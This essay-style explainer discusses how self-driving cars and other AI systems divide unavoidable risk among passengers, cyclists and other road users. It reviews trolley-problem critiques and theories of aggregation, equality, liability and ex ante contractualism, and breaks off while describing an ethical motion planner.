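# Who Should Bear the Risk When an AI System Cannot Avoid Harm

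## What it means for an AI system to distribute unavoidable risk

An AI system that acts under uncertainty will sometimes harm someone, and the people who design it influence who that will be. For example, a self-driving car may come up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while a truck approaches in the other lane. The car has room to pass and will very likely do so safely. But each extra inch it leaves the cyclist brings it an inch nearer the truck, and whoever wrote the software has determined, knowingly or not, where between the two the car will drive.

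*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) uses almost this scene, adapted from *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019). If the car hits the cyclist, the cyclist takes nearly all of the injury, but if it hits the truck, the people in the car do, because the truck is heavier. Comparing the two dangers requires a common measure, usually expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Geisslinger and colleagues write it as R = p(u) × H(u), where u is the path the car follows, p the probability of a collision on that path, and H the harm the collision would do. In the invented example that follows, severity runs from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst), and collisions are counted per million passes.

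| Car's position | Cyclist's expected harm | Passenger's expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearer the cyclist | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Nearer the truck | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 3.8 |

Moving towards the truck lowers the total risk but doubles the passenger's. A change that lowers one group's risk by raising another's is a risk transfer, even when total risk falls, as it does here. The risk distribution is the division of expected harm among everyone the system affects. The passenger is the user, the person the system serves. The company that runs the car is the operator. The cyclist is a third party, someone the system can harm who neither uses nor operates it, and is also a bystander because they are physically nearby.

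Expected harm does not distinguish a 1 in 100 chance of an injury of severity 0.01 from a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst possible injury (severity 1). The formula does not determine whether a system should treat the two risks alike.

### Why the risk cannot be zero

Unavoidable risk, also called residual risk, is the chance of harm that remains after every reasonable precaution, short of not using the system. For self-driving cars, it comes partly from physics. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that cars are heavy and fast and often cannot stop in time, while pedestrians, cyclists, animals and human drivers change direction without warning. The rest comes from what the software cannot know, because sensors are noisy and have a limited range, parked vehicles hide whatever is behind them, and nobody can predict another road user's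 intentions exactly. Handing control to a person at the last moment rarely helps, because people take too long to switch their attention to the road. Nyholm, in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* (2018), likens a car with no plan for crashes to the *Titanic* without lifeboats. Early crashes killed people both inside and outside the cars. In 2016 a man died in a Tesla running in "autopilot" mode when it hit a white truck that its sensors had missed, and in 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona.

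Classical motion planners, the software that chooses a robot's path, come close to forbidding all risk, and in crowds they run into what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classes every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. This happens because the planner predicts where each pedestrian might go and rules out any path that crosses one of those areas. A cautious prediction covers a wide area, and with enough pedestrians the areas join up until no path is left.

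According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot that knows each person's path perfectly can still freeze if its software has no model of how people and robots make room for one another. Adding such a model addresses the problem, but a robot that counts on people to step aside gives them part of the work of avoiding a collision and part of the danger if they fail. *Frozone* (2020) instead presents a method that assumes no cooperation and steers the robot around places where it would probably get stuck.

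An overcautious robot also starts to perform poorly well before it stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites one study in which performance became three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots froze completely only at 0.55. A self-driving car that creeps across an intersection shows a milder form of the same overcaution.

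A system that acts at all must therefore accept some probability of harm, and somebody bears that risk. Doing nothing also carries risk. A car that halts in a fast lane endangers its passengers and the driver behind, and a fleet that never leaves the depot leaves the roads to human drivers, who kill people too. Bonnefon and colleagues note that, by the most optimistic estimates, autonomous cars would eliminate 90% of traffic deaths; even if the true figure were a small fraction of that, more people would die if the cars were kept off the road. They also quote the German ethics code for automated driving, which allows licensing only if the systems cause less harm than human drivers. That benchmark is sensible, but it applies to total harm, so a fleet could meet it and still kill more cyclists than human drivers do.

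### A rule set in advance

A human driver caught between the cyclist and the truck also divides risk, but does so in a fraction of a second, mostly by instinct, and while sitting in one of the vehicles that might crash. Although a self-driving car computes its path on the spot, Nyholm and Smids argue that the morally important decision came earlier, when people decided how the car would respond. Those people had time to consult lawyers, ethicists, risk experts and ordinary citizens, and to weigh anything they thought relevant, so they cannot plead panic, which excuses a good deal in a driver. They can also revise the rule after a crash, as Google promised to do when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016.

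The people who decide how a self-driving car distributes risk are usually not riding in it or cycling near it. They impose a risk that other people run, which is a reason to hold their justification to a higher standard than a driver's.

An AI system also applies the same rule many times. If one driver's habit of passing cyclists too closely adds two collisions per million passes, that habit will probably never hurt anyone. In a fleet that makes a hundred million passes a year, the same habit adds 200 collisions a year. Choosing the fleet's passing rule is therefore a decision about who gets hurt, even though no single pass looks like one.

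Planning ahead may change which principles apply. The German ethics commission, as Geisslinger and colleagues report, rejects sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims, but it allows software to minimise the number of victims when this is a matter of probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims would be. The distinction is defensible but less comfortable than it looks, because a rule written before anyone knows who the cyclist will be still applies to a particular person when the car pulls out to pass.

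### The dispute over the trolley problem

Much of the argument about such rules draws on a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the driver can steer it on to another track, where it will kill one. Most people think the driver may turn the trolley, but most also think it would be wrong to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop it, although one person dies and five are saved in both cases. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why those judgements differ, but writers on self-driving cars often use the name for any forced choice between victims.

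Nyholm and Smids use a trolley case to show what such cases leave out. A truck veers into the path of a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking. In practice, the car's software has no measurement of the truck's load, and the truck driver may steer back or brake half a second before impact. The road may be slippery, the passengers may or may not be wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump clear. These uncertainties change the question, because many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the pedestrian might accept a 1% chance of doing so to save five. Trolley cases don't help with the probabilities in between. The transport researcher Noah Goodall, whose work Nyholm surveys, concluded that the field should turn to risk management, while keeping such cases as a stress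 test for proposed rules.

The trolley problem also gives one person a single choice between two tracks, whereas a car's planner picks from a continuous range of paths, and many people have a stake in how it picks. Johannes Himmelreich, another critic, thinks this makes the problem political. Because people disagree deeply about morality, he argues, a society needs a compromise it can live with, and no individual's verdict on a dilemma will supply one. Finally, everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, but people in traffic may not be. Nyholm (2023) reports in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Frances Kamm, a leading contributor to the trolley literature, makes this point herself. So does Antti Kauppinen, who argues that people responsible for a dangerous situation may fairly bear more of its risk.

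Keeling (2019) gives the best defence of using trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. He observes that although no gas is ideal, the ideal gas law still tells us a lot about real gases. Trolley cases likewise simplify a situation so that we can see which features make an act right or wrong. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. If the car brakes, the motorcycle will kill several pedestrians; if it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him and save them. A rule that the car should simply minimise harm would require it to run him down. Keeling thinks braking is plainly permissible, and if he is right, something besides the amount of harm matters, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

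His answer to the point about uncertainty is more technical. On the standard theory of choice under risk, an agent should pick the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(wᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

where each wᵢ is a way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or does not), cr(wᵢ) is the agent's degree of belief in it, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what the action leads to in that case. Uncertainty enters through cr. Trolley cases bear only on u, and somebody has to settle u before there is any expected value to calculate.

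This seems right as far as it goes, since a designer cannot learn from a probability estimate whether killing is worse than letting die. Keeling also concedes that trolley verdicts make poor instructions for a car, because an algorithm built on them would need data on how many people a collision involves and each person's chance of survival. But trolley cases also leave out chance. Suppose two rules for passing a cyclist carry the same chance of one death, but one puts the whole chance on the cyclist and the other splits it evenly between cyclist and passenger. On any given day, either rule results in one death or, far more probably, none. The rules differ in how they spread the chance of death. Keeling defines an outcome broadly enough to include that difference, but a thought experiment without chance cannot show how much it matters. Someone deciding how to divide risk can therefore use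 trolley cases to help work out what counts as a harm or a wrong, but not what counts as a fair share.

Engineers and car companies object, on more practical grounds, that these dilemmas hardly ever happen. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues from vehicle dynamics that a car's best emergency stop resolves all of them. A tyre has limited grip, so swerving leaves less of it for braking. Himmelreich adds that a car moving fast enough to face a true dilemma will have too little control to choose whom it hits, while one slow enough to choose is unlikely to face such a dilemma. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends a similar rule on moral grounds. He argues that a car should not swerve unless it can do so without imposing risk on others, even if one would divert the trolley in the original problem. Geisslinger and colleagues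 reply to Davnall that braking in a straight line need not be best when the obstacles are at different distances.

Self-driving cars distribute risk even outside emergencies. A car passing a cyclist may have working brakes and a clear view, but its position in the lane still shifts risk from one person to another. Google described in a 2014 patent how a car might position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure. Bonnefon and colleagues treat such choices as a statistical version of the trolley problem, in which the car never selects a victim but its design determines who faces the greater risk of becoming one. Regulators have dealt with similar shifts in risk before. Bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, increase the danger to vulnerable road users (those without a protective shell, such as pedestrians and cyclists), and the European Union prohibited them without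 first resolving a moral dilemma.

### The same problem without a road

Many AI systems are classifiers, which give each case a score and act when the score passes a threshold. They can err by acting when there was no need (a false positive) or by failing to act when there was (a false negative). Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, and raising it does the reverse. A more accurate classifier can make both errors rarer, but unless it is perfect, the threshold still determines who suffers the remaining errors, because false positives and false negatives often harm different people.

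A medical triage system that sends more callers to hospital misses fewer heart attacks, but it also fills the emergency department with people who did not need to come, to the detriment of those who did. A moderation filter that removes posts on weaker suspicion protects more targets of abuse but also silences more people who broke no rule. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, can pause for approval before each doubtful step, which takes up the user's time. If it continues without asking, it exposes third parties to side effects, which are changes it causes that are not part of its task.

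Each of these systems raises three questions. How do its designers specify the distribution of risk, if they do? How does training shape it, given that a system can learn a distribution from data without anyone choosing it? Once the system is in use, how can anyone check who actually bears the harm?

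## Principles for deciding who should bear the risk

Suppose a self-driving car has four ways to pass a cyclist while another driver approaches. Each manoeuvre carries some expected harm for the passenger, the cyclist and the other driver, measured as collisions per million passes multiplied by their severity. The figures are invented.

| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Other driver | Total | Highest individual risk |
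|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| D | 9 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 9 |

A designer who wants the least total harm will choose A. One who wants everyone to run the same risk will choose B, and one who wants to protect whoever is worst off will choose C. A designer who thinks the person who chose the ride should bear its risk will choose D. All four can agree on every number in the table, so better sensors would not end their disagreement.

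### Total harm and the limits of adding

A strong argument for manoeuvre A is that it minimises total harm, which treats a unit of harm as equally bad whoever suffers it. Every other manoeuvre adds at least one unit. The three people would also have a self-interested reason to prefer A before learning which of them would be the passenger, the cyclist or the other driver. If each had an equal chance of being in any of these positions, each would face an expected harm of about 3.3 under A, 3.7 under C or D, and 5 under B.

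But people's places on the road are not random. Someone who cycles to work every day and never rides in a self-driving car will repeatedly bear the 8 and gain nothing from the passenger's 1.

Adding harms together also has odd results when the harms differ in kind. Kauppinen (2020), in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must either risk permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or run an equal risk of starting a rock slide that would destroy a thousand people's parked cars but injure nobody. If the losses are simply added up, enough cars outweigh the arm, and the driver should endanger the cyclist. Kauppinen thinks the driver should risk the rock slide instead, which seems right.

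The philosopher T. M. Scanlon avoids such results by not adding different people's harms together. On his theory, contractualism, an act is right if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person's objection is considered separately. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Ann's claim is stronger than any other individual's, so on this view she should be saved no matter how many people would get headaches.

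But if claims never add up, it is unclear why anyone should save five people rather than one. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denied that the numbers alone give a reason to. He argued that nobody suffers five deaths and that each of the six people has as much to lose as the others, so he would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance. Few philosophers have followed him that far. Kauppinen says that a driver who must hit either one innocent person or three should surely steer towards the one.

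Alex Voorhoeve has proposed a middle position, which Kauppinen adapts. Harms add up, but a person's harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the harms on the other side. Three deaths therefore outweigh one, but no number of wrecked cars outweighs the loss of an arm. In the table, moving from A to C takes 4 units off the cyclist and adds 5 to the other two people. If the cyclist's units are mostly a risk of death and the others' are mostly bruises, the bruises don't count and C is better. If all three risk death, A is still better.

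The table cannot show which of these is true, because expected harm combines probability and severity into one number. A designer who accepts Voorhoeve's limit has to consider the two separately. Kauppinen sketches a way to do this, with about five classes of harm, from death down to property damage. The car would try to avoid deaths first and would consider the next class only when the probability of killing someone was negligible. Its choice would then depend almost entirely on how "negligible" is defined, since every manoeuvre carries some chance of death.

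Taurek's coin toss is more appealing when the claims on each side are equal. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes a case in which one of two people must be harmed, and the harm would be the same for either. Tossing a coin seems fairer than picking one of them, yet the two procedures come out equally good in an ordinary expected-value calculation. Other philosophers defend weighted lotteries, in which a group of five might get a 5/6 chance of rescue and a lone person 1/6, so that the larger group has better odds but everyone keeps some chance.

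Software can randomise in an emergency, which a human driver cannot. A coin toss between A and D would give the passenger an expected harm of 5, the cyclist 4.5 and the other driver 1. Everyone would do at least as well as under B, and the total expected harm would be only 10.5. Still, C leaves nobody with an expected harm above 4. A lottery is a fair way to allocate a harm that must fall on somebody, but it is a poor substitute for a manoeuvre that divides the risk better.

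### Equality and the worst-off

The case for B, a rule of equal risk, is that nobody on this stretch of road has done anything to deserve more danger than anyone else. The rule would also stop a company from gradually changing its software to favour the people who pay for it.

Yet C is safer than B for all three people, so anyone who prefers B must be willing to make everyone worse off for the sake of an even distribution. Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, so C can be better overall even though B is better in one respect. The reply works, but it limits equality to helping choose between manoeuvres when neither is better for everyone. For example, C and D both total 11, and equality is a reason to prefer C.

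A rule that protects the worst-off person never requires levelling down, because it depends on how much risk that person bears, not on the gap between people. The choice can also be justified to each person. The cyclist can object to A by pointing to C, where nobody bears as much as 8, and the passenger can object to D on the same ground. Nobody has an equally strong objection to C, since every alternative leaves someone with more than 4. John Rawls defended a related principle for the institutions of a whole society by asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in it. The same thought experiment favoured A earlier. People will pick A if they care only about their average prospects, but C if they fear ending up as the cyclist.

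The problem with this rule is that it protects the worst-off regardless of the harm to others. Suppose a fifth manoeuvre would lower the passenger's and the cyclist's risk from 4 to 3.9 but raise the risk of forty people on a nearby bus from almost nothing to 3.9 each. Strict priority for the worst-off would require this manoeuvre. A sensible alternative is to give the worst-off person's harm extra weight rather than absolute priority, so that a large enough harm to others can outweigh it. Somebody must then choose the weight, and the formulas in a car's planner contain such a weight.

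### Making the person who created the risk carry it

The principles of total harm, equality and priority for the worst-off all leave out how people came to be in danger. Kauppinen thinks this is a serious omission and uses two cases to show why.

In a hypothetical case called Reckless, three students racing each other home jump over a wall and land in front of Ricky's truck. She cannot brake in time, so she must either hit them or steer on to the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Steering towards Sven would put one life at risk instead of three, but Kauppinen holds that it would be wrong because the students' own recklessness forced the choice on her.

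In Lost Runners, three marathon runners jump over a barrier in front of a car. They reasonably believe the route is closed to traffic, but misleading signs have sent them the wrong way. Like the students, they caused the danger, but they had no way of knowing it. Here Kauppinen thinks the driver should steer towards the lone pedestrian, because all four people are equally innocent and one death is better than three.

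The students, unlike the runners, are morally liable to this harm, meaning that they have lost the right not to bear it. The idea comes from Jeff McMahan's work on self-defence. Liability does not imply that the students deserve to be hurt, and a person can be liable without being to blame at all. McMahan gives the example of a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. He argues that the pedestrian may kill the driver if nothing else will save her, because the driver chose to set a dangerous machine in motion.

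Kauppinen gives three conditions for moral liability in an accident. The person could have known that the act carried a non-negligible risk of leading to such an accident, had an alternative that didn't require unreasonable sacrifice, and acted voluntarily. Students fleeing a terrorist attack would not meet the second condition, so they would keep their rights. If someone meets all three, anyone able to redirect the harm has a presumptive duty to shift it towards that person, ideally in proportion to their responsibility.

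He then applies this to Jerry, the Conscientious User. Jerry's self-driving car is well maintained and up to date, but freak circumstances send it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. It can hit her or carry Jerry into a ravine. The argument runs as follows:

1. Even a conscientious user voluntarily does something that they should know may put another person in serious danger, assuming that the alternatives are not unreasonably costly.
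2. Anyone who does this is morally liable, to some degree, to harm when the danger arises.
3. So the user is morally liable, though only to a low degree.
4. Someone sunbathing in a park is not morally liable to harm from traffic.
5. A third party who can direct an unavoidable risk at either a liable or a non-liable person must direct it at the liable one, unless something like a catastrophe or a special obligation intervenes.
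6. The programmer is, and should be, such a third party.
7. So the programmer must ensure that the car, by default, directs the risk or the larger share of it towards the user.

The sixth premise explains why a car might have to drive into a ravine even if a human driver would not have to. A driver in Jerry's position may be entitled to save her own life, since morality perhaps cannot demand that she sacrifice it. The programmer has no such excuse because the programmer's life is not at stake. Kauppinen also argues that users have no right to program their cars to save them, because accepting the rule in advance exposes them to only a minute chance of dying, whereas a driver at the ravine's edge faces almost certain death.

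Since Jerry's moral liability is low, Kauppinen would like Janey to share some of the burden, and he suggests a lottery with perhaps a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and a 1/5 chance of risking Janey's. Applying the same odds to D and A in the table would give the passenger 7.4, the cyclist 2.4 and the other driver 1. But the other driver also chose to travel by car, and Kauppinen says that a conscientious user is no less responsible than a conscientious ordinary driver. If so, the duty to protect people who did not create the risk need not fall on the user alone, and a manoeuvre that gave the passenger and the other driver 5 each and the cyclist 1 would fit his principle better than D does.

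### How well the argument holds up

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin take a position that conflicts with Kauppinen's first premise. They accept that users impose a risk on others, but argue that a user whose car crashes did the same as every other user and was unlucky. They conclude that users should share the responsibility as a group, and that a tax or compulsory insurance could spread the cost. Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not moral liability.

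The two views are more similar than they seem. Insurance can spread the financial cost of a crash but not the injuries, so it does not determine where the car should steer. But if every car in a fleet follows the same user-first rule for bearing risk, every user carries a small extra risk before anyone crashes, which is one way to share the burden across the group, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin wanted.

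Burri (2020), in *Morally permissible risk imposition and liability to defensive harm*, presents a more serious challenge. She criticises McMahan's theory, but Kauppinen relies on the same idea, that people may fairly bear the results of risks they chose to take, while nobody should bear the results of another person's choice. Burri imagines a careful driver whose disability makes walking painful. She dislikes the risks of driving and thinks twice before every trip. The pedestrian in her path loves walking and cycling and has no driving licence. He gives up nothing by avoiding imposing risk on others, but she would have to give up much of what makes her life go well.

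Kauppinen's first premise exempts disabled passengers who cannot drive from bearing the risk, because their alternatives are unreasonably burdensome. This exemption could cover many users, since people who cannot drive are among those with the most to gain from self-driving cars. A car that applied it would have to steer differently depending on who was inside, and a pedestrian would face more danger from a disabled passenger's car than from anyone else's. A uniform default would avoid this difference, but it would impose on some users a risk that their choices do not justify.

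Burri also imagines a society in which everyone drives equally often and could have taken public transport instead. One evening a careful driver's car veers towards a pedestrian. He can tell her that she chose to drive, but he makes the same choice every day, and only luck put her behind the wheel this time. In Burri's view, responsibility supports making risk-creators pay only under five conditions:

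- People have substantively equal opportunities.
- They can reasonably avoid the risky activity.
- Everyone knows the rule in advance.
- Some independent moral reason favours the rule.
- People differ in the risks they impose on one another.

She thinks these conditions do not generally hold, and she would tie moral liability to culpability instead. This seriously weakens the claim that choosing a ride is enough to make a user liable. But a regulator could publish the rule, and cyclists and car passengers do impose different risks. There are also independent reasons for the rule, since the user benefits from the trip and, as economists point out, people who bear the costs of an activity tend not to overuse it. Making users bear the risk first may therefore be good policy even if their choice to ride justifies it less than Kauppinen supposes.

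Bhargava and Berkey argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that if self-driving cars become much safer for other people than human drivers, and are as available, affordable and useful as ordinary cars, driving yourself will be wrong for the same reason that driving drunk is wrong. Someone who needs a car would then be obliged to ride in a self-driving one, and it is strange to say that people make themselves liable by doing what morality requires. Kauppinen could answer that the real alternative is not to travel by car at all, but this answer is less convincing for a commuter in the countryside than for one with a good bus service.

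Kauppinen himself noted that to apply his principle fully, a car would have to judge people's responsibility, which requires knowing what those in the road could have foreseen. He thought present and near-future machines could not do this in real time. He saw this as a reason, though not a decisive one, to restrict self-driving cars or to have humans drive where many people are around, even though he accepted that human control would probably lead to more accidents overall.

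Much of the appeal of the user-first default is that it doesn't require judging anyone's state of mind, but it gives the wrong result in Reckless. Suppose we replace Ricky's truck with a self-driving car that can either hit the students or crash into a wall with its passenger. A car following this default always favours outsiders, so it would hit the wall and harm its passenger because the students took a risk for fun. Better recognition of recklessness would help only up to a point. Ricky and her counterpart in Lost Runners draw on people's clothes and on what they know about the day, and a machine might use the same clues. But a car allowed to steer towards people who look reckless would sometimes misjudge innocent people and injure them, and they would have no chance to explain themselves.

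### Does a maker owe special protection to its user?

In 2016 Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems at Mercedes-Benz, gave the opposite answer: "Save the one in the car." He reasoned that if a company can be sure of preventing only one death, it should prevent that one. Other arguments also support this position. A passenger has handed over all control and cannot brake or swerve in self-defence. Doctors and lawyers rightly put their own patients and clients first. And if people refuse to buy cars that might sacrifice them, they will keep driving themselves, which could lead to more deaths than an impartial rule would prevent.

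The argument from certainty is weak, because a company's ignorance about people outside the car is partly its own doing. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles and the ethical tension between occupant and non-occupant safety*, warn that von Hugo's reasoning could lead a manufacturer to keep improving safety for passengers, about whom a car can more easily collect data, while neglecting everyone else. They also criticise proposals that cyclists wear electronic beacons so that cars can detect them, because this shifts the work of staying safe on to people who never bought the car. A technical setting can also shift risk on to people outside the car, as in the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. According to the preliminary accident report that Borenstein and colleagues quote, Uber's system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was necessary, but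 Uber had disabled emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce erratic behaviour.

The analogy with doctors gives only limited support for favouring an AI system's user. A doctor may give a patient time that a stranger could have used, but may not injure the stranger to help the patient. Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, tests the point with a car taking a badly injured passenger to hospital down a narrow road, where a pedestrian lies trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die of the injuries, and if it continues, it will kill the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car should have to stop, because driving on would do harm and stopping would only allow it. The case also shows that a bystander's protection does not depend on the passenger's moral liability, since someone who urgently needs a hospital has no reasonable alternative to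 travelling.

Woollard adds that philosophers developed the rule against doing harm with human agents in mind, and that its exact form for self-driving cars remains unsettled. This matters in ordinary traffic because when a car must choose a position in its lane, every option creates some risk for somebody, and it may be impossible to say which option merely allows harm.

Bhargava and Berkey argue that if self-driving cars are safer overall, even an impartial program will leave their occupants safer than they would be driving themselves. A manufacturer can therefore offer buyers greater safety without giving its passengers' lives extra weight. Surveys would be needed to find out whether buyers agree.

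A maker has special duties to its users, such as building good restraints and keeping the software up to date. These duties may also help choose between options that are otherwise close. They give a reason to prefer C to D, where the total is the same and the passenger's risk falls from 9 to 4. They do not justify choosing A over C, which would double the cyclist's risk to protect a paying customer, because a contract between a company and its customer cannot take away the rights of a person who never signed it.

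### Judging a rule before or after the harm

Contractualism requires that a principle be justifiable to each person, but it leaves open whether to consider that person's view before or after the harm occurs. Someone about to share the road with a fleet of self-driving cars may accept a rule that they would have strong reason to reject after being hit.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the view from before the fact, which philosophers call *ex ante*. Rüger sets out his main example. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines:

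- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 whose names the government knows.

Under the second vaccine, about 1,000 children will almost certainly die. If each person's complaint depends on the actual outcome (the *ex post* view), the dead children's complaints are the strongest and the first vaccine wins. Frick thinks this is a mistake. Consider one child, Ann, and rate full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. The first vaccine gives her 8, and the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. Afterwards, the government can tell each family that it did what was in their child's interest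 at the time. It cannot say this to the families of the 1,000 named children under the third vaccine, which Frick rejects.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin use the same reasoning to defend self-driving cars against an objection by Patrick Lin. If the cars halved the 32,000 yearly deaths in Lin's example, they might save 20,000 people but kill 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that seat belts also kill a few people but are still in the interest of everyone who wears one. Their reply depends on their own condition that no identifiable group's risk may rise.

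That condition matters in the four-manoeuvre example. Suppose human drivers making the same pass expose each of the three people to an expected harm of 6. A fleet using A would cut the total expected harm from 18 to 10 but raise the cyclist's risk from 6 to 8. D would raise the passenger's risk from 6 to 9. B and C would lower everyone's risk, and C would lower it more. If people took turns as cyclist and passenger, A could still benefit everybody, but a person who only cycles would be right to object. An official comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers should therefore report the risk to cyclists separately.

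Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim would be. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and forces someone to choose whom he shoots. One option is Zeta, whose box is ordinary glass and who would die. The other is the remaining 25, whose thicker glass would save their lives but leave them disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale from 0 (dead) to 10 (unharmed). A contractualist saves Zeta, since her complaint is far stronger than any of theirs. But suppose the boxes are opaque, so that nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. Each hostage's prospects are then 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, if the villain shoots at the ordinary glass box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. In this case, Frick's view implies that the chooser should have the villain shoot the person behind the ordinary glass.

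The only change is in what the others know about the victim, and Rüger finds it implausible that this could reverse the verdict. Judging risks in advance also allows small harms to be added together again. Each hostage accepts a small chance of death to avoid a likely disfigurement, and together their choices sacrifice one person's life to spare 25 people a lesser harm. Rüger concludes that contractualists should amend the view that judges harms after the fact. A fleet's designers always face the opaque-box case, because they can predict that a rule for passing will kill someone but cannot know whom.

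Zameska (2025) raises a further difficulty for the after-the-fact view in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*. Someone must either fire a revolver with one loaded chamber out of six at a person, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. The probability of a death is the same. Zameska argues that a contractualist should destroy the box, because the person facing the gun certainly exists and has a claim to justification, while the box may contain nobody with such a claim. In traffic, this reasoning would favour protecting a cyclist in plain view over a child who might be behind a parked van, even if the expected harm were equal. That would be a worrying rule for a car, because people would get less protection when its sensors cannot detect them.

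Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes combining the two views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also argues against relying on prior risk alone, because that fails to explain why victims of a justified practice deserve compensation. Combining the views seems more sensible, since a car company can still owe an injured cyclist something even if its rule lowered her risk.

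### One decision or the whole fleet's

The choice of perspective also affects how cautious a car should be. An artificial agent acts on someone's behalf, but it's often unclear whose. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent could represent the individual user, who faces one decision at a time, or the designers and regulators, who decide for every car at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while a car with two people inside approaches from behind in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, or 0.003 expected deaths. Changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing both people in the other car, or 0.002 expected deaths. Designers usually build such systems to maximise an expected value, which here favours changing lanes. Thoma thinks many people would stay in lane even after reflection,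 to rule out killing two people, and she doesn't consider that choice irrational or immoral.

Across 100,000 such decisions, all made in the same way and with independent outcomes, staying in lane leads to about 300 deaths and changing lanes to about 200. Staying in lane has less than a 0.1% chance of leading to fewer than 250 deaths, and changing lanes has roughly a 0.7% chance of leading to more than 250. Caution that seemed reasonable in one driver would therefore almost certainly lead to around a hundred more deaths.

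Thoma does not claim that this settles the matter in the designers' favor. Reasonable people disagree about risk, and one way to respect that is to let each user choose how cautious the car should be. Users also ride in the cars and live with the memory of what happens, so they may feel responsible for choices they would never have made. If companies or regulators decide for everyone, they centralize decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. The two groups cannot share the decision either, since a car has to be programmed from one perspective or the other, and it seems unfair to hold people responsible for a choice that makes sense only from someone else's perspective.

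For a fleet's basic safety rules, the designers' perspective is still the better one. They decide all the cases at once, and most of the people at risk outside the car never agreed to the level of risk its owner prefers. But Thoma's arithmetic assumes independent outcomes, and cars running the same software can share the same mistake. If the true chance of a fatal crash when changing lanes were 0.2% rather than 0.1%, the fleet would kill about 400 people instead of 200, and the supposedly cautious option would have been better. Because an error in their estimates can affect the whole fleet, designers have a reason to be careful that a single driver does not have.

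The larger scale does not settle who should bear the risk, either. Across 100 million passes, A produces 1,000 units of harm and C produces 1,100, so a designer can be nearly certain that A will do less harm in total. The designer can be equally certain that cyclists will suffer 800 of those units under A but only 400 under C.

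## How a self-driving car's planner divides risk among road users

A car's motion planner can follow a principle only after someone has written it as mathematics. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents an open-source planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, whose cost function has separate terms for total risk, equality, the worst-off person and responsibility. The planner also caps the risk that the car may normally take. Geisslinger's doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), amends one of the formulas and adds further tests.

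Ten times a second, the planner does the following:

1. It generates many trajectories, which are possible paths and speeds for the next two seconds.
2. It predicts where every other road user it has detected will go.
3. For each trajectory, it estimates every road user's probability of a collision and the harm that the collision would do.
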